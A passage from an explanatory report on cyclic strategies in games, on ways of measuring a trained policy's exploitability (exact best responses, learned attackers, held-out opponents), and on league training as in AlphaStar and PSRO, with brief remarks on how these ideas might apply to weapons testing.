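These strategies lose on purpose half the time, and Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that people are unlikely to play them. They also acknowledge that the theorem does not prove the top narrows. The evidence for narrowing comes from measurements on nine games. Eight are small: Hex on a 3×3 board, Go and Quoridor each on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, noughts and crosses, a version of it in which making a line loses, and Connect Four. For each of these, the team generated 2,000 players by running search programs at different depths and with different random seeds, including some programs that tried to lose.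 Removing duplicates left about 1,000 players per game. The ninth game is StarCraft II, for which the team used 900 agents that DeepMind had trained for its AlphaStar program.

To measure the width, they used Nash clustering. This method finds a Nash equilibrium of the whole table and puts every strategy that the equilibrium mixture uses into the first cluster. It then removes those strategies and repeats the process until none are left. In the four-agent example, the first cluster is A, B and C, and the second is D. Each cluster as a whole at least ties with every later one, although a single member may lose to a strategy in a later cluster. The width at each level is the number of strategies in that cluster. In all nine games, the clusters were largest at intermediate strength and smaller at both ends, but even in 3×3 Go the strongest cluster contained more than one strategy.

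One reason to be cautious about this result is that the AlphaStar agents were not a fair sample of StarCraft strategies, because DeepMind had trained many of them specifically to beat earlier ones. Czarnecki and colleagues say that their StarCraft data describe AlphaStar's training more than the game itself. They also found the same shape in random tables, where each strategy has a random strength and each pairing a random bonus. Most strategies in such a table are of middling strength, so most of the loops form among them by chance. They offer this as a simple model of games of skill, but it also suggests that the shape could arise from sampling more middling strategies than very strong or very weak ones.

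### Why the width sets a minimum population

If the hypothesis is right, it is a reason to train against a population of saved agents instead of only the latest. For example, a fifth policy, E, might beat A, B and C 60% of the time each. A learner facing only A can succeed by switching to C, which does even better than E against A, so it may go round the loop without ever trying E. If the learner has to beat all three, only E works, because each policy in the loop loses to one of the others.

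Czarnecki and colleagues proved a general version of this result for an idealised game whose strategies form layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, and loops exist only within layers. Each new agent must beat every agent in the saved population, and then replaces one of them. The learner is certain to keep reaching higher layers if the population has at least as many agents as the largest remaining layer has strategies. A learner that starts above the largest layer, for instance because it first imitated human experts, can use a smaller population. Nobody can calculate the required population size for a large game, because that would require searching the whole game.

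They also tested the idea on their measured tables with a less strict rule, under which a newcomer had to beat the population only on average. The team always chose the weakest strategy that qualified. Small populations went round in circles, larger ones got stronger before they got stuck, and above some critical size nearly all reached the best strategy. The Core War experiments in the previous section fit this pattern, since evolving warriors against ten earlier winners instead of one removed most of the loops. AlphaStar's designers also added agents to find weaknesses in the others, as a later section explains.

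### Human chess and xiangqi

The players in the eight small games were all search programs, which may not play like people. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, therefore used human games. They collected more than a billion records from two chess websites, Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server, and sampled 120,000 Lichess games from each month. The records don't show a player's strategy, so they grouped players into narrow bands of Elo-type rating and treated each band as one strategy. One band's result against another was its average score over both colours.

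Cluster size and the number of three-way loops both peaked at ratings between about 1300 and 1700, and the pattern was similar in every year Sanjaya and colleagues examined. Most players on the sites also have ratings in this range. The researchers suggest that people get stuck there because they have to learn to deal with so many different styles. In the simulated training, populations of 50 or more bands reached the top, while smaller ones could get stuck.

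*JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to more than 10,000 human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and again found the most loops at mid-level ratings.

The method may explain part of this agreement. When the records contained no games between two bands, both teams filled the gap with the result that Elo predicts. Elo's predictions are transitive by construction, so they can't produce a loop on their own. Gaps are most likely at very high and very low ratings, where there are few players and where the hypothesis predicts few loops. The smaller xiangqi data set probably had more gaps. Each band also averages over thousands of people with different styles, which could hide loops between individual players. The human records are therefore compatible with a spinning top, but they support it less strongly than a billion games might suggest.

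Li and colleagues also looked for loops in self-play, using a xiangqi program they had trained with AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play method. They report that three versions saved during training formed a loop, with win rates of 62%, 54% and 63%. (They name the wrong players for the last pairing.) Each pair played at least 100 games. Over 100 games, chance alone typically moves a win rate by about five points, so the 54% could easily be an even match, and the result suggests a loop without firmly establishing one.

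### Would contests between weapons have the same shape?

Czarnecki and colleagues' argument applies to games that people chose to keep playing because practice improved their results, and conflicts between weapons are not selected that way. Some games that theorists invented for study do not narrow at the top. In one of them, Colonel Blotto, two players each divide a fixed number of troops among several battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a field wins it. Any predictable division has a counter, so a strong player has to choose randomly among many divisions, and the clusters kept growing as the strategies got stronger. In Balduzzi and colleagues' 2019 experiments on Blotto-type games, self-play did far worse than methods that trained against a whole population. A commander who has to divide interceptors among several targets without knowing where the attacking drones will go faces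 a similar problem.

A dogfight may be closer to chess, since speed, accuracy and good flying help against almost any opponent. Real conflicts probably combine differences in general skill with choices of sensors, decoys and formations that counter one another. Balduzzi and colleagues note that loops often arise when players move simultaneously or have hidden information, and both are normal in combat. The studies also assume that both sides have the same options or can swap sides and play again, neither of which is true of two armed forces with different equipment.

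Even in a game where loops become rarer as strategies get stronger, it is hard to know how few remain among the best strategies. A search program can get close to perfect play on a 3×3 board, but nobody has a sample of the strongest strategies in a large game to measure. Go on the full board should be close to an ideal game of skill, yet weak programs have beaten superhuman ones, as a later section explains.

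Balduzzi and colleagues also point out that a policy that appears inferior may belong to a loop that nobody has fully observed. Suppose one state has developed only A and B from the first table. In its tests, A wins 70% of the time, so it deploys A and discards B. If the other state has secretly developed C, A will lose 70% of its encounters with C, while B would have won 70%.

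## How is the exploitability of a trained policy measured?

In the example at the end of the previous section, the first state tested A only against the opponents it already had, so it could not find out that C would beat A. A stricter test would search all possible opponents for the one against which A does worst. Exploitability measures this worst case as how much a best-responding opponent gains against a policy, compared with the value of the game.

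### Exploitability and NashConv

Let vᵢ* be the value of the game to player i, πᵢ that player's policy, and b(πᵢ) the opponent's best response to it. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define the shortfall of a single policy as

δᵢ(πᵢ) = vᵢ* − vᵢ(πᵢ, b(πᵢ))

Adding up both players' shortfalls gives a quantity called NashConv, and dividing by the number of players gives the exploitability of the pair:

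NashConv(π) = δ₁(π₁) + δ₂(π₂)

Exploitability(π) = NashConv(π) / 2

In a two-player zero-sum game, v₁* and v₂* cancel out, so NashConv is the sum of what the two best responders win. Researchers can therefore measure a policy's exploitability without first solving the game.

The rock-paper-scissors player from the first section, who plays rock half the time, loses an average of 0.25 per game to an opponent who always plays paper. The value of the game is 0, so the shortfall is 0.25. If both players use this policy, NashConv is 0.5 and exploitability is 0.25. If both always play rock, exploitability is 1, the highest possible in this game. Testing the two policies against an opponent who plays each move equally often would not reveal this difference, because both average 0 against that opponent.

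Papers define exploitability differently. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) reports the sum of the two players' shortfalls. *StratFormer* (2026) reports half that sum, and *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) reports the larger shortfall. If one player favours rock as above and the other mixes evenly, these definitions give 0.25, 0.125 and 0.25 respectively.

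Exploitability is also a crude measure in games like chess, where nothing is hidden. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with a single losing line has the same exploitability as one that always resigns, since a best response beats both every time. They suggest also recording how much training an attacker needs to find the weakness.

### Exact best responses

The most reliable method is to calculate the best response exactly. This means working backwards from the ends of the game and choosing the best action at each point. When information is hidden, the best responder can't tell some situations apart, so it has to choose the action that does best on average across them, with each situation weighted by how likely it is given the frozen policy. The result is the true exploitability, but the calculation requires the frozen policy's action probabilities in every situation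 and has to cover the whole game.

Computing exploitability exactly takes about 30 microseconds for Leduc poker, a toy game with six cards and 936 information states (distinct situations as a player sees them). Timbers and colleagues describe it as barely feasible for two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and roughly 10¹⁴ decision points. It is infeasible for no-limit hold'em, which has around 10¹⁶⁰, and Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰.

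Until recently, most researchers reported exact exploitability only for games about the size of Leduc. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) extended the calculation to five games with between 6 and 27 million information states. Four are versions of noughts and crosses and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves, and the fifth is the bluffing game Liar's Dice. The paper used a representation about a thousand times more compact than the full game tree, and each calculation took roughly 30 to 90 seconds. The standard software library ran out of memory on all five games on a machine with 256 gigabytes.

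The team then compared seven learning algorithms over 7,000 training runs, which took more than 345,000 hours of processor time. Three were general-purpose policy-gradient methods trained by self-play, which make actions that scored well more likely. The other four were designed for games with hidden information, but none of them did better than the general-purpose methods. One of the four, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), repeatedly adds a best response to a growing population of policies. In each of the four board games, at least half of the PSRO settings tried had an exploitability above 0.98, where 1 means a best response wins every game. Rudolph and colleagues warn that they tested only the original version of PSRO and stopped every run after 10 million steps, so newer versions or longer training might do better.

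The general-purpose methods were still far from equilibrium. One of them, magnetic mirror descent, had an exploitability of around 0.14 in one version of hidden noughts and crosses and 0.20 in one version of hidden Hex. In Hex, which has no draws, 0.20 means the attacker, playing each side half the time, wins about 60% of its games. A conventional solver, which stores separate probabilities for every information state instead of using a neural network, reached about 0.0004 and 0.001 in the same two games.

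Policy-gradient methods usually include a small bonus for keeping the policy random, and the size of this bonus made a large difference to exploitability. The policies were least exploitable on average with a bonus between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. Training with the default settings could therefore produce a much more exploitable policy than necessary.

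Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, improved on these results. In self-play, the feedback for an action depends partly on which random actions happen to follow it. They reduced this noise by averaging over the actions that could have followed. Their method had more than 15% lower exact exploitability than four tuned alternatives in hidden noughts and crosses, hidden Hex and Liar's Dice. For scale, a 15% reduction would take a policy from 0.20 to 0.17. (Their Liar's Dice has more than three times as many information states as Rudolph and colleagues report for a game of the same name, so the results for that game may not be comparable.)

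### Learned and search-based attackers

In larger games, researchers usually freeze the policy and train an attacker against it instead. Timbers and colleagues built an attacker that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. At each turn, the attacker samples the victim's hidden cards according to how likely they are, given the victim's policy and past actions. It then simulates how the game might continue, and the network learns from the results.

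The attacker's winnings are a lower bound on exploitability, because a true best response would win at least as much. In Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, where exploitability can be calculated exactly, the attackers won between 86% and nearly 100% of the exact value. An attack in Leduc took 150 seconds, about 5 million times as long as the exact calculation. The attacks on chess and Go programs used 68 of Google's specialised AI chips for a day.

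Poker researchers already had an attacker that needed less computation, called local best response, which Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling presented in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016). It also works out which cards the victim might hold, but it looks only a short way ahead and assumes that the victim will call every bet after that. Lisý and Bowling used it to show that several leading poker programs, including the second- and third-placed entries in that year's computer poker competition, were substantially more exploitable than a player who folds every hand, even though these programs had beaten most of their rivals.

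Timbers and colleagues compared the two attackers on three deliberately bad hold'em policies, for which the exact NashConv is easy to calculate. The figures are in units of the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.

| Frozen policy | Exact NashConv | Learned attacker | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
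| Acts at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

The learned attacker missed almost a third of its possible winnings against the policy that always calls. Local best response did well against that policy because its built-in assumption happened to be correct, but it missed about a third of its possible winnings against the random policy. Which attacker is more suitable therefore depends on the victim's weakness, which the tester doesn't know in advance.

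### Why a failed attack proves little

An attacker that wins consistently proves that the policy has a weakness, but one that fails may have been too weak to exploit it. There is sometimes direct evidence of this. When Kubíček and colleagues trained attackers against policies for a version of Colonel Blotto, some of the measured exploitabilities were negative. True exploitability can't be below zero, so those attackers did worse than a player would have done by ignoring the victim and playing an equilibrium policy.

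Timbers and colleagues had a similar experience in chess when they trained their own version of AlphaZero and attacked copies saved at different stages. The attacker beat the copy from 50,000 training updates but none from 100,000 or later. The later copies were not especially strong, however. Even with search, the finished program could beat the chess engine Stockfish at level 5 but no higher. The team suspected that the attacker failed against the later copies because it never won a game by chance and so had nothing to learn from. The same problem stopped some of the simulated wrestlers from improving once their opponents got too far ahead.

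The outcome also depends on how much computing the attacker gets. In the poker experiments, the number of continuations it simulated per move had a "massive impact" on the results. Access to the victim also matters, because an attacker that can look up the victim's action probabilities can infer hidden cards much better than one that only watches it play. A developer can give a test attacker this access, but an enemy would normally have to steal a copy of the policy to get it. Giving an attacker more options doesn't always help it. Timbers and colleagues report that local best response sometimes won more when it could only fold or call than when it could also raise, although it could have ignored the extra options.

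In Go, their attacker did find a way to win, although it took longer when the victim searched more before each move. The attacker played on until the board was almost full, and the victim then passed in a position that it wrongly evaluated as a win. Human players would have removed the attacker's dead stones and given the victim the win, but the scoring software left the stones on the board. Whether this is only an opponent exploit or also a simulator exploit depends on which rules the software was supposed to represent (see the later section on attacks against the Go program KataGo). Exploitability is always relative to the simulator's rules, so a high measured value may partly reflect a bug, and even an exact calculation leaves out any real move that the simulator does not allow.

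### Held-out opponents and human players

A test that takes less compute is to play the policy against held-out opponents, which it did not meet in training. This requires no attacker, only enough games to average out luck. If a held-out opponent wins, its winnings above the value of the game are a lower bound on the policy's exploitability. If it loses, the result only suggests that the policy is strong. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such tests can reward brittle agents that exploit peculiar flaws in the test opponents.

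A match against a nearly perfect opponent can fail to reveal most of a policy's weakness, because an equilibrium policy doesn't adapt to exploit its opponent's mistakes. Timbers and colleagues trained a policy for Leduc poker with a standard learning algorithm and played it against one extremely close to equilibrium. The near-equilibrium policy won 0.72 a game, about 30% of what a best response would have won. The trained policy's exact exploitability was slightly worse than that of a policy that acts at random.

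Researchers still usually test policies for the largest games against held-out opponents. Fan and Farina's no-limit hold'em policy won 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand against Slumbot, a strong poker program, over a million hands. They do not consider this a decisive win. Kubíček and colleagues' policy won 13.5 ± 36.7 thousandths per hand against the same program over 900,000 hands, a result indistinguishable from a draw. Fan and Farina also beat the previous best program at Dou Dizhu, a card game in which two players team up against a third. With three players, even an exploitability of zero would show only that the policies form an equilibrium, not that any one of them is safe on its own.

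Kubíček and colleagues also tested their hold'em policy with local best response and report −1,622.7 ± 158.9, presumably in thousandths of a big blind per hand. They don't state in the main text whose winnings these are. If they are the attacker's, the attack failed badly and the policy's exploitability remains unknown. If they are the policy's, it loses more than twice as much as a player who folds every hand, even though it drew with Slumbot. So neither of the two hold'em results against Slumbot is good evidence of low exploitability.

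A high win rate against people has the same limitation. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent for an online strategy game with a partly hidden map. The agent won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games, including 189 of 256 against the player whom the community considers the best ever. This is convincing evidence that it is stronger than the people it played. But a win rate is an average over the opponents an agent faced, while exploitability depends on how it does against the opponent best able to beat it. An agent with the same record could still lose every game to an opening that none of these players had tried. Most people who play a ranked game want to win that game, so they have little reason to spend hundreds of games probing for a flaw. A later section describes what happened when OpenAI opened its Dota 2 program, OpenAI Five, to the public.

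A less exploitable policy can have a lower win rate than a more exploitable one. In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can reach, and win by capturing the king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) presents Obscuro, a superhuman program for this game that aims for equilibrium play. Obscuro sometimes leaves its king open to capture on the third move, so a beginner who knows the right two opening moves will occasionally beat it. Its exploitability can still be low, because a gamble that sometimes loses can be the right choice on average. According to the paper, Obscuro may also do worse against weak players than a program designed to exploit them.

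### Relative population performance

If beating one policy usually means losing to another, it may make more sense to measure a whole population. In 2019, Balduzzi and colleagues proposed relative population performance, which compares two populations P and Q by letting each side choose its best mixture. Testers first play every policy in P against every policy in Q and record the average results in a table A. They then find a Nash equilibrium (p, q) of that table, where p gives the odds of choosing each policy in P and q does the same for Q. *Simplex Neural Population Learning* (2022) writes the score as

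v(P, Q) = pᵀ A q = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ Aᵢⱼ qⱼ

In the earlier example, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Scoring a win as +1 and a loss as −1 turns a 70% win rate into an average of +0.4. Suppose one state has only A and B, and the other has all three. The first state's best mixture is A two thirds of the time and B one third, and the second's is A two thirds and C one third. The first state then averages −0.13, or a win rate of about 43%. It would do worse if it always used A, because A averages −0.4 against C.

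The −0.13 also gives a lower bound on exploitability, because any mixture of A and B loses at least that much to some policy the other state has. Exploitability can be higher if a policy outside the tested populations does better. For example, a population of A, B and C scores 0 against itself but averages −0.2 against policy E from the previous section, which beats each of them 60% of the time. The score therefore depends on which populations the testers compare, as do AlphaStar's population scores in the next section.

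The method needs no new training, but the number of pairings grows with the product of the population sizes, and each pairing takes many games. It also misses some differences between populations. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example of two populations that tie at equilibrium, although one would win more against an opponent who only played rock. The equilibrium assumes that both sides know the whole table of results. Two states that had trained their policies in secret would not know it, so the first might still deploy A every time.

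## How does league training counter narrow strategies?

League training pits a policy against opponents that exploit its weaknesses while it can still adapt. An attacker trained against a finished policy can also reveal a weakness, but by then the policy has stopped learning. DeepMind developed league training for AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, by extending two older ways of choosing training opponents.

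### Fictitious self-play

Plain self-play trains a policy against its latest copy, so the policy can forget how to beat older ones. In fictitious self-play, each new policy trains against opponents drawn with equal probability from all the earlier policies. George Brown proposed the underlying idea in 1951 as a way of solving games step by step.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors learner starts with rock and then always plays the best response to the mix of its past policies. It plays paper twice, switches to scissors once scissors does as well as paper against that mix, and later returns to rock. The latest policy cycles through the moves as in plain self-play, but it stays on each move for longer and longer, and each move's share of the whole history approaches one third. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues note in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*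 that this mixture of past policies converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The guarantee doesn't extend to the newest policy, which in this example is always a single predictable move. Playing safely requires keeping all the policies and picking from them at random, or training another network to imitate their average.

DeepMind's post *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that even fictitious self-play did not produce strong StarCraft agents. One reason is that the learner plays every saved player equally often, so it spends many games on opponents it already beats nearly every time. It also seldom faces a rare but effective counter-strategy. If one of 100 saved players has found a winning trick, the learner meets it in 1% of its games and can score well on average without learning to beat it.

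### Response oracles

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the method that did badly in Rudolph and colleagues' board games, replace the equal weighting with one calculated from results. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, set it out as a loop:

1. Start with one random policy per player.
2. Play all the saved policies against each other and record the average results in a table.
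3. Calculate from the table how often each saved policy should appear as an opponent.
4. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn with those odds.
5. Save the new policy and go back to step 2.

Several older methods differ only in step 3. Putting all the weight on the latest policy gives the learner that cycles from rock to paper to scissors forever. Equal weights give fictitious play. Using a Nash equilibrium of the table gives double oracle, which solves rock-paper-scissors quickly. It starts with rock and adds paper. The equilibrium between those two is always to play paper, so it adds scissors. The equilibrium of all three is to mix them evenly, and no policy can beat that mix on average, so the algorithm stops.

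Double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in a finite two-player zero-sum game if each response is exact. But in the worst case it has to add every strategy in the game first, as it did here, and nobody can do that for Go or StarCraft. Training against the equilibrium alone can also miss weaknesses. In the earlier table, A, B and C all beat the weak policy D, so the equilibrium never uses D, and a new policy could lose to D without ever facing it in training. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every saved policy at least a small chance of being the opponent.

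In one experiment, two agents played laser tag, scoring by hitting each other with beams of light and losing nothing for being hit. With ordinary independent training, agents that had learned together scored well, but when they were paired with agents from separate runs of the same training, their combined score fell by between 34% and 72%, depending on the map. A parallel version of PSRO cut the loss to between 5.5% and 15%. In two other games, where the agents had less need to react to each other, there was hardly any loss even with independent training.

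In Leduc poker, PSRO reduced exploitability faster at first and won more against fixed, weaker opponents, but a neural version of fictitious self-play ended up less exploitable. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that fictitious self-play found a safer average policy, while PSRO learned to recognise and exploit particular mistakes.

PSRO is also slow, because each new policy may have to relearn the basics of the game before it can respond to other policies. This matters little in Leduc poker, but a StarCraft agent has to learn to run an economy before it can learn to counter air attacks.

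### The three roles in AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct buildings and train armies, and each sees only what its own units can see. Each player chooses one of three races, which have different units. A game takes about ten minutes and thousands of actions, with roughly 10²⁶ possible choices at each step.

DeepMind compares the league to how people practise. Someone who wants to improve may ask a friend to attack repeatedly in one particular way. The friend's job is to expose flaws, even with a strategy that would lose to most opponents. AlphaStar's league therefore trained 12 agents at once, in three roles. Agents periodically saved frozen copies of themselves, called players, for the others to practise against.

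| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number** | 3, one per race | 3, one per race | 6, two per race |
| **Opponents** | Current main agents and all saved players | Main agents, current or past | All saved players |
| **Saves a copy** | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every saved player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
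| **Resets** | Never | After every save | With 25% probability after a save |

Main agents are the ones DeepMind wanted to use. They play 35% of their games against the latest main agents, as in ordinary self-play. Another 50% are against players from the league's whole history, mostly those they find hard to beat. The last 15% are against older main players they can no longer beat and past main exploiters, or are used for more self-play if there are no such opponents.

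A main exploiter looks for weaknesses in the current main agents. If it wins less than 20% of the time, it plays half its games against their earlier versions until it has learned enough to compete. A league exploiter looks for a strategy that no saved player can counter. Neither has to be good in general, and main exploiters never target league exploiters, so a league exploiter can keep a strategy that is easy to beat.

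Resetting an exploiter returns it to its starting policy, which was trained to imitate human players. This encourages variety, because an exploiter that kept training would begin each new search from the last trick it had found, even after the main agents had learned to counter that trick.

Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* describes how AlphaStar used a single unit to plug a gap it had left in a defensive wall of buildings. Oriol Vinyals attributed this to reinforcement learning in general and "especially" to the exploiters, because an exploiter would probably have slipped through an imperfect wall.

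### How the league chooses opponents

The league picks saved players by a rule called prioritised fictitious self-play. Let x_B be the learner's current win rate against player B. The probability of choosing B is

P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C)

where the sum runs over all the candidate players C, and f is one of two weightings:

f_hard(x) = (1 − x)^p

f_var(x) = x(1 − x)

The first, which is the default, favours opponents that the learner usually loses to, and a larger p favours them more strongly. The second favours evenly matched opponents. Suppose p is 2 and the learner beats three candidates 95%, 50% and 20% of the time. The default weights are 0.05² = 0.0025, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.8² = 0.64, which add up to 0.8925. Dividing each weight by this total gives the shares in the third column.

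| Learner's win rate | Equal weighting | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 33% | 0.3% | 10% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 55% |
| 20% | 33% | 72% | 35% |

The difference is larger in a big league. If the learner beats 99 of 100 saved players 95% of the time but beats the last one only 20% of the time, the default rule gives that one player 72% of the games, compared with 1% under equal weighting. Training therefore pushes the learner to improve its worst result instead of its average, even if only one player has found a counter-strategy. Exploitability is also a worst-case measure, but here the worst case covers only players already in the league.

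An opponent that the learner always beats gets no games, so the learner could forget how to beat it. To prevent this, the league keeps re-estimating the win rates, and an old opponent that starts winning again returns to the schedule. When the learner is weak, the default rule would mostly match it with opponents far too strong to learn from, so main exploiters and struggling main agents use x(1 − x) instead.

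### What the ablations found

Each of the 12 agents trained on 32 of Google's AI chips for 44 days, and together they produced almost 900 saved players. The final main agents reached Grandmaster, the top human league, with all three races and were rated above 99.8% of ranked players.

That result alone doesn't show which parts of the method mattered. Vinyals and colleagues therefore ran ablations, which are smaller experiments that leave out one ingredient at a time. These used a single map, one race and 10 billion training steps. The first compared three leagues:

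| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1824 | 62% |

Under the team's rating model, a gain of 284 Elo points means winning about three in four games against the original agent. The population scores are win rates, so 50% would be an even match. They rose much more sharply than Elo, as expected if exploiters mainly remove weaknesses that only some opponents can use.

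The Elo test may somewhat favour agents trained against exploiters. Its opponents included 17 strategies that the team picked by hand, such as an early attack with flying units, and 40 players from the full league. Half of those players were league exploiters, whose strategies may have resembled ones these agents had met in training.

A second ablation compared ways of choosing opponents, without any exploiters. To measure forgetting, the team took an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaged it over training. Plain self-play scored 46%, so on average the agent lost slightly more than half its games to at least one older version. The methods that practised against past players scored about 70%, but two of them produced weaker agents overall. Ordinary fictitious self-play reached only 1143 Elo and the prioritised version 1273, compared with 1519 for plain self-play.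 An equal mix of plain and prioritised fictitious self-play reached 1540, so adding past opponents to self-play greatly reduced forgetting but hardly changed the rating.

In the full league, newer main agents beat older ones fairly consistently. Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors loops across the whole league, in which each agent beat the next at least 70% of the time. About 3 million loops included at least one exploiter, while only around 200 consisted entirely of main agents. The exploiters thus supplied most of the cyclic strategies, which the main agents had to learn to cope with.

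The main agents also improved over time against the hand-picked strategies, which they had not trained against. (The caption to the relevant chart states the reverse, apparently by mistake.) Meanwhile, the main exploiters became less successful. The team takes both trends as signs that the main agents were growing more robust. But late exploiters may have failed because the remaining weaknesses took longer to find, even if there were still many of them. Each main exploiter restarted from the same policy and had at most 4 billion steps, while the main agents kept all their experience.

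### Human replays

The league's agents began by learning to imitate human StarCraft players, first from 971,000 recorded games by players in roughly the top 22%, and then from 16,000 wins by much stronger players. Imitation alone ranked the agents above 84% of human players.

Imitation was necessary because most new strategies do badly at first. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will usually lose if it tries building aircraft, because it hasn't learned to use them, so training will discourage the attempt. It is very unlikely to find by chance the thousands of actions needed to build an air force and use it well. The surfing seekers in hide-and-seek faced the same problem on a much smaller scale.

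Human games also influenced the later stages of training. Every agent paid a penalty when its choices drifted too far from the imitation policy. In some games, a main agent also received extra reward for following an opening and a choice of units taken from a human game. The effects on Elo were larger than those of the exploiters:

| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
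| Imitation as the starting point | 1020 |
| With the penalty for drifting away | 1400 |
| With rewards for human strategies as well | 1540 |

On the same scale, the game's built-in "very easy" opponent scored 418, so the agent trained without human data was worse than a program meant for beginners. It might have improved with more training, since the ablations were short. Still, reinforcement learning that started from human play scored only 84 points higher than imitation alone, and adding the two methods that kept the agents close to human strategies raised the score by another 520.

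The exploiters started from human play too, so the league mostly explored strategies that people had already used and variations on them. This suited a program that would play against people. An armed force training a new kind of drone would have no comparable archive of fights between such drones.

### What the exploiters can miss

A league can prepare its main agents only for strategies that its exploiters find. The proofs for fictitious play and double oracle assume true best responses or close approximations, but an exploiter is a neural network with limited training time. After 4 billion steps, a main exploiter saves a copy and resets even if it has not succeeded, so serious weaknesses may remain in the main agents.

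AlphaStar's rating doesn't show whether people could learn to exploit it. It played under anonymous accounts against whichever opponents the matching system chose, so people had little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". The next section describes how people beat AlphaStar.

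Evidence from fighting games is less encouraging. *FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) presents a test platform built from five classic arcade games, including Street Fighter, with league training and PSRO among its methods. It reports that, without human demonstrations, it was difficult to train an agent that could not be exploited. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) gives figures for what appears to be the same platform. A new exploiter trained against a frozen league-trained policy beat it about 94% of the time from either side of the screen. The 2026 work still concludes that leagues and PSRO can make policies more robust, presumably because policies trained without them did even worse.

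Training against attackers that learn seems to work better than training against a fixed one. In *Learning to Contest* (2026), a group of agents has to share resources fairly while a free-rider tries to take more than its share. An unprotected group scored 6 on the paper's exploitability measure. Groups trained against a fixed greedy opponent scored between 1.90 and 2.24, and groups trained against a growing pool of learned exploiters scored between 1.20 and 1.51. The task is cooperative and has only one kind of attack, so these results give only limited support for leagues in combat games.

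If a state used a league to test a weapon, the same limit would apply, because the exploiters could try only the equipment and tactics in the state's own simulator.

### Smaller leagues and cheaper exploiters

Few organisations could afford the computing power for AlphaStar's league, and later projects tried to use less. *TStarBot-X* (2020) trained a StarCraft II league with one main agent and eight exploiters. Over 57 days, it used 96 graphics processors for training and 48 for running the agents, compared with AlphaStar's 384 AI chips. The league played about 25.7 million matches and ended with 583 players, 452 of them exploiters.

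*An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) applied a simpler league to simulated football. The league's exploiter starts from scratch each generation and trains only against the newest main agent. The designers can also reward one exploiter for attacking and another for defending, which makes different styles of play more likely.

Exploiters become a bottleneck as a league goes on, because finding a weakness takes longer once the main agent has fixed the obvious ones. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax Exploiter*, sped them up by using the main agent's own judgement of its position. Many agents contain a function Q that estimates how well they will do after each possible action. The exploiter's reward at each step becomes

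R′ = R − α · γ · max Q_main

where R is the ordinary reward for winning or losing, γ slightly discounts the future, and max Q_main is the main agent's estimate for its best available action. The second term applies only while the game is still going. The exploiter thus receives a hint after every action, whereas before it learned only at the end whether it had won. The factor α is small, at 0.01 in the largest experiment, because the main agent's estimates can be wrong.

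That experiment used For Honor, a sword-fighting game by Ubisoft, and counted an exploiter as successful once it won 85% of duels against the frozen main agent. In about 100 hours, the new method produced 16 successful exploiters and the standard method produced 13. In a comparison of the best main agent from each method over 1,000 duels, the agent trained with the new exploiters beat the one trained with standard exploiters 80% of the time. It beat two others, whose exploiters received hand-designed rewards, 70% and 66% of the time.

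The hint may be least useful for finding the most surprising weaknesses. In the attack on a Go program described in the previous section, the victim passed because it wrongly predicted a win. Giving an exploiter less reward whenever its victim predicted a win would have discouraged the exploiter from reaching that position, at least until it had won that way a few times.

Researchers are also still modifying response oracles. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), language models write the new policies as readable programs. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) aims to eliminate the computation needed to play all the saved policies against each other.

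### Regularised self-play

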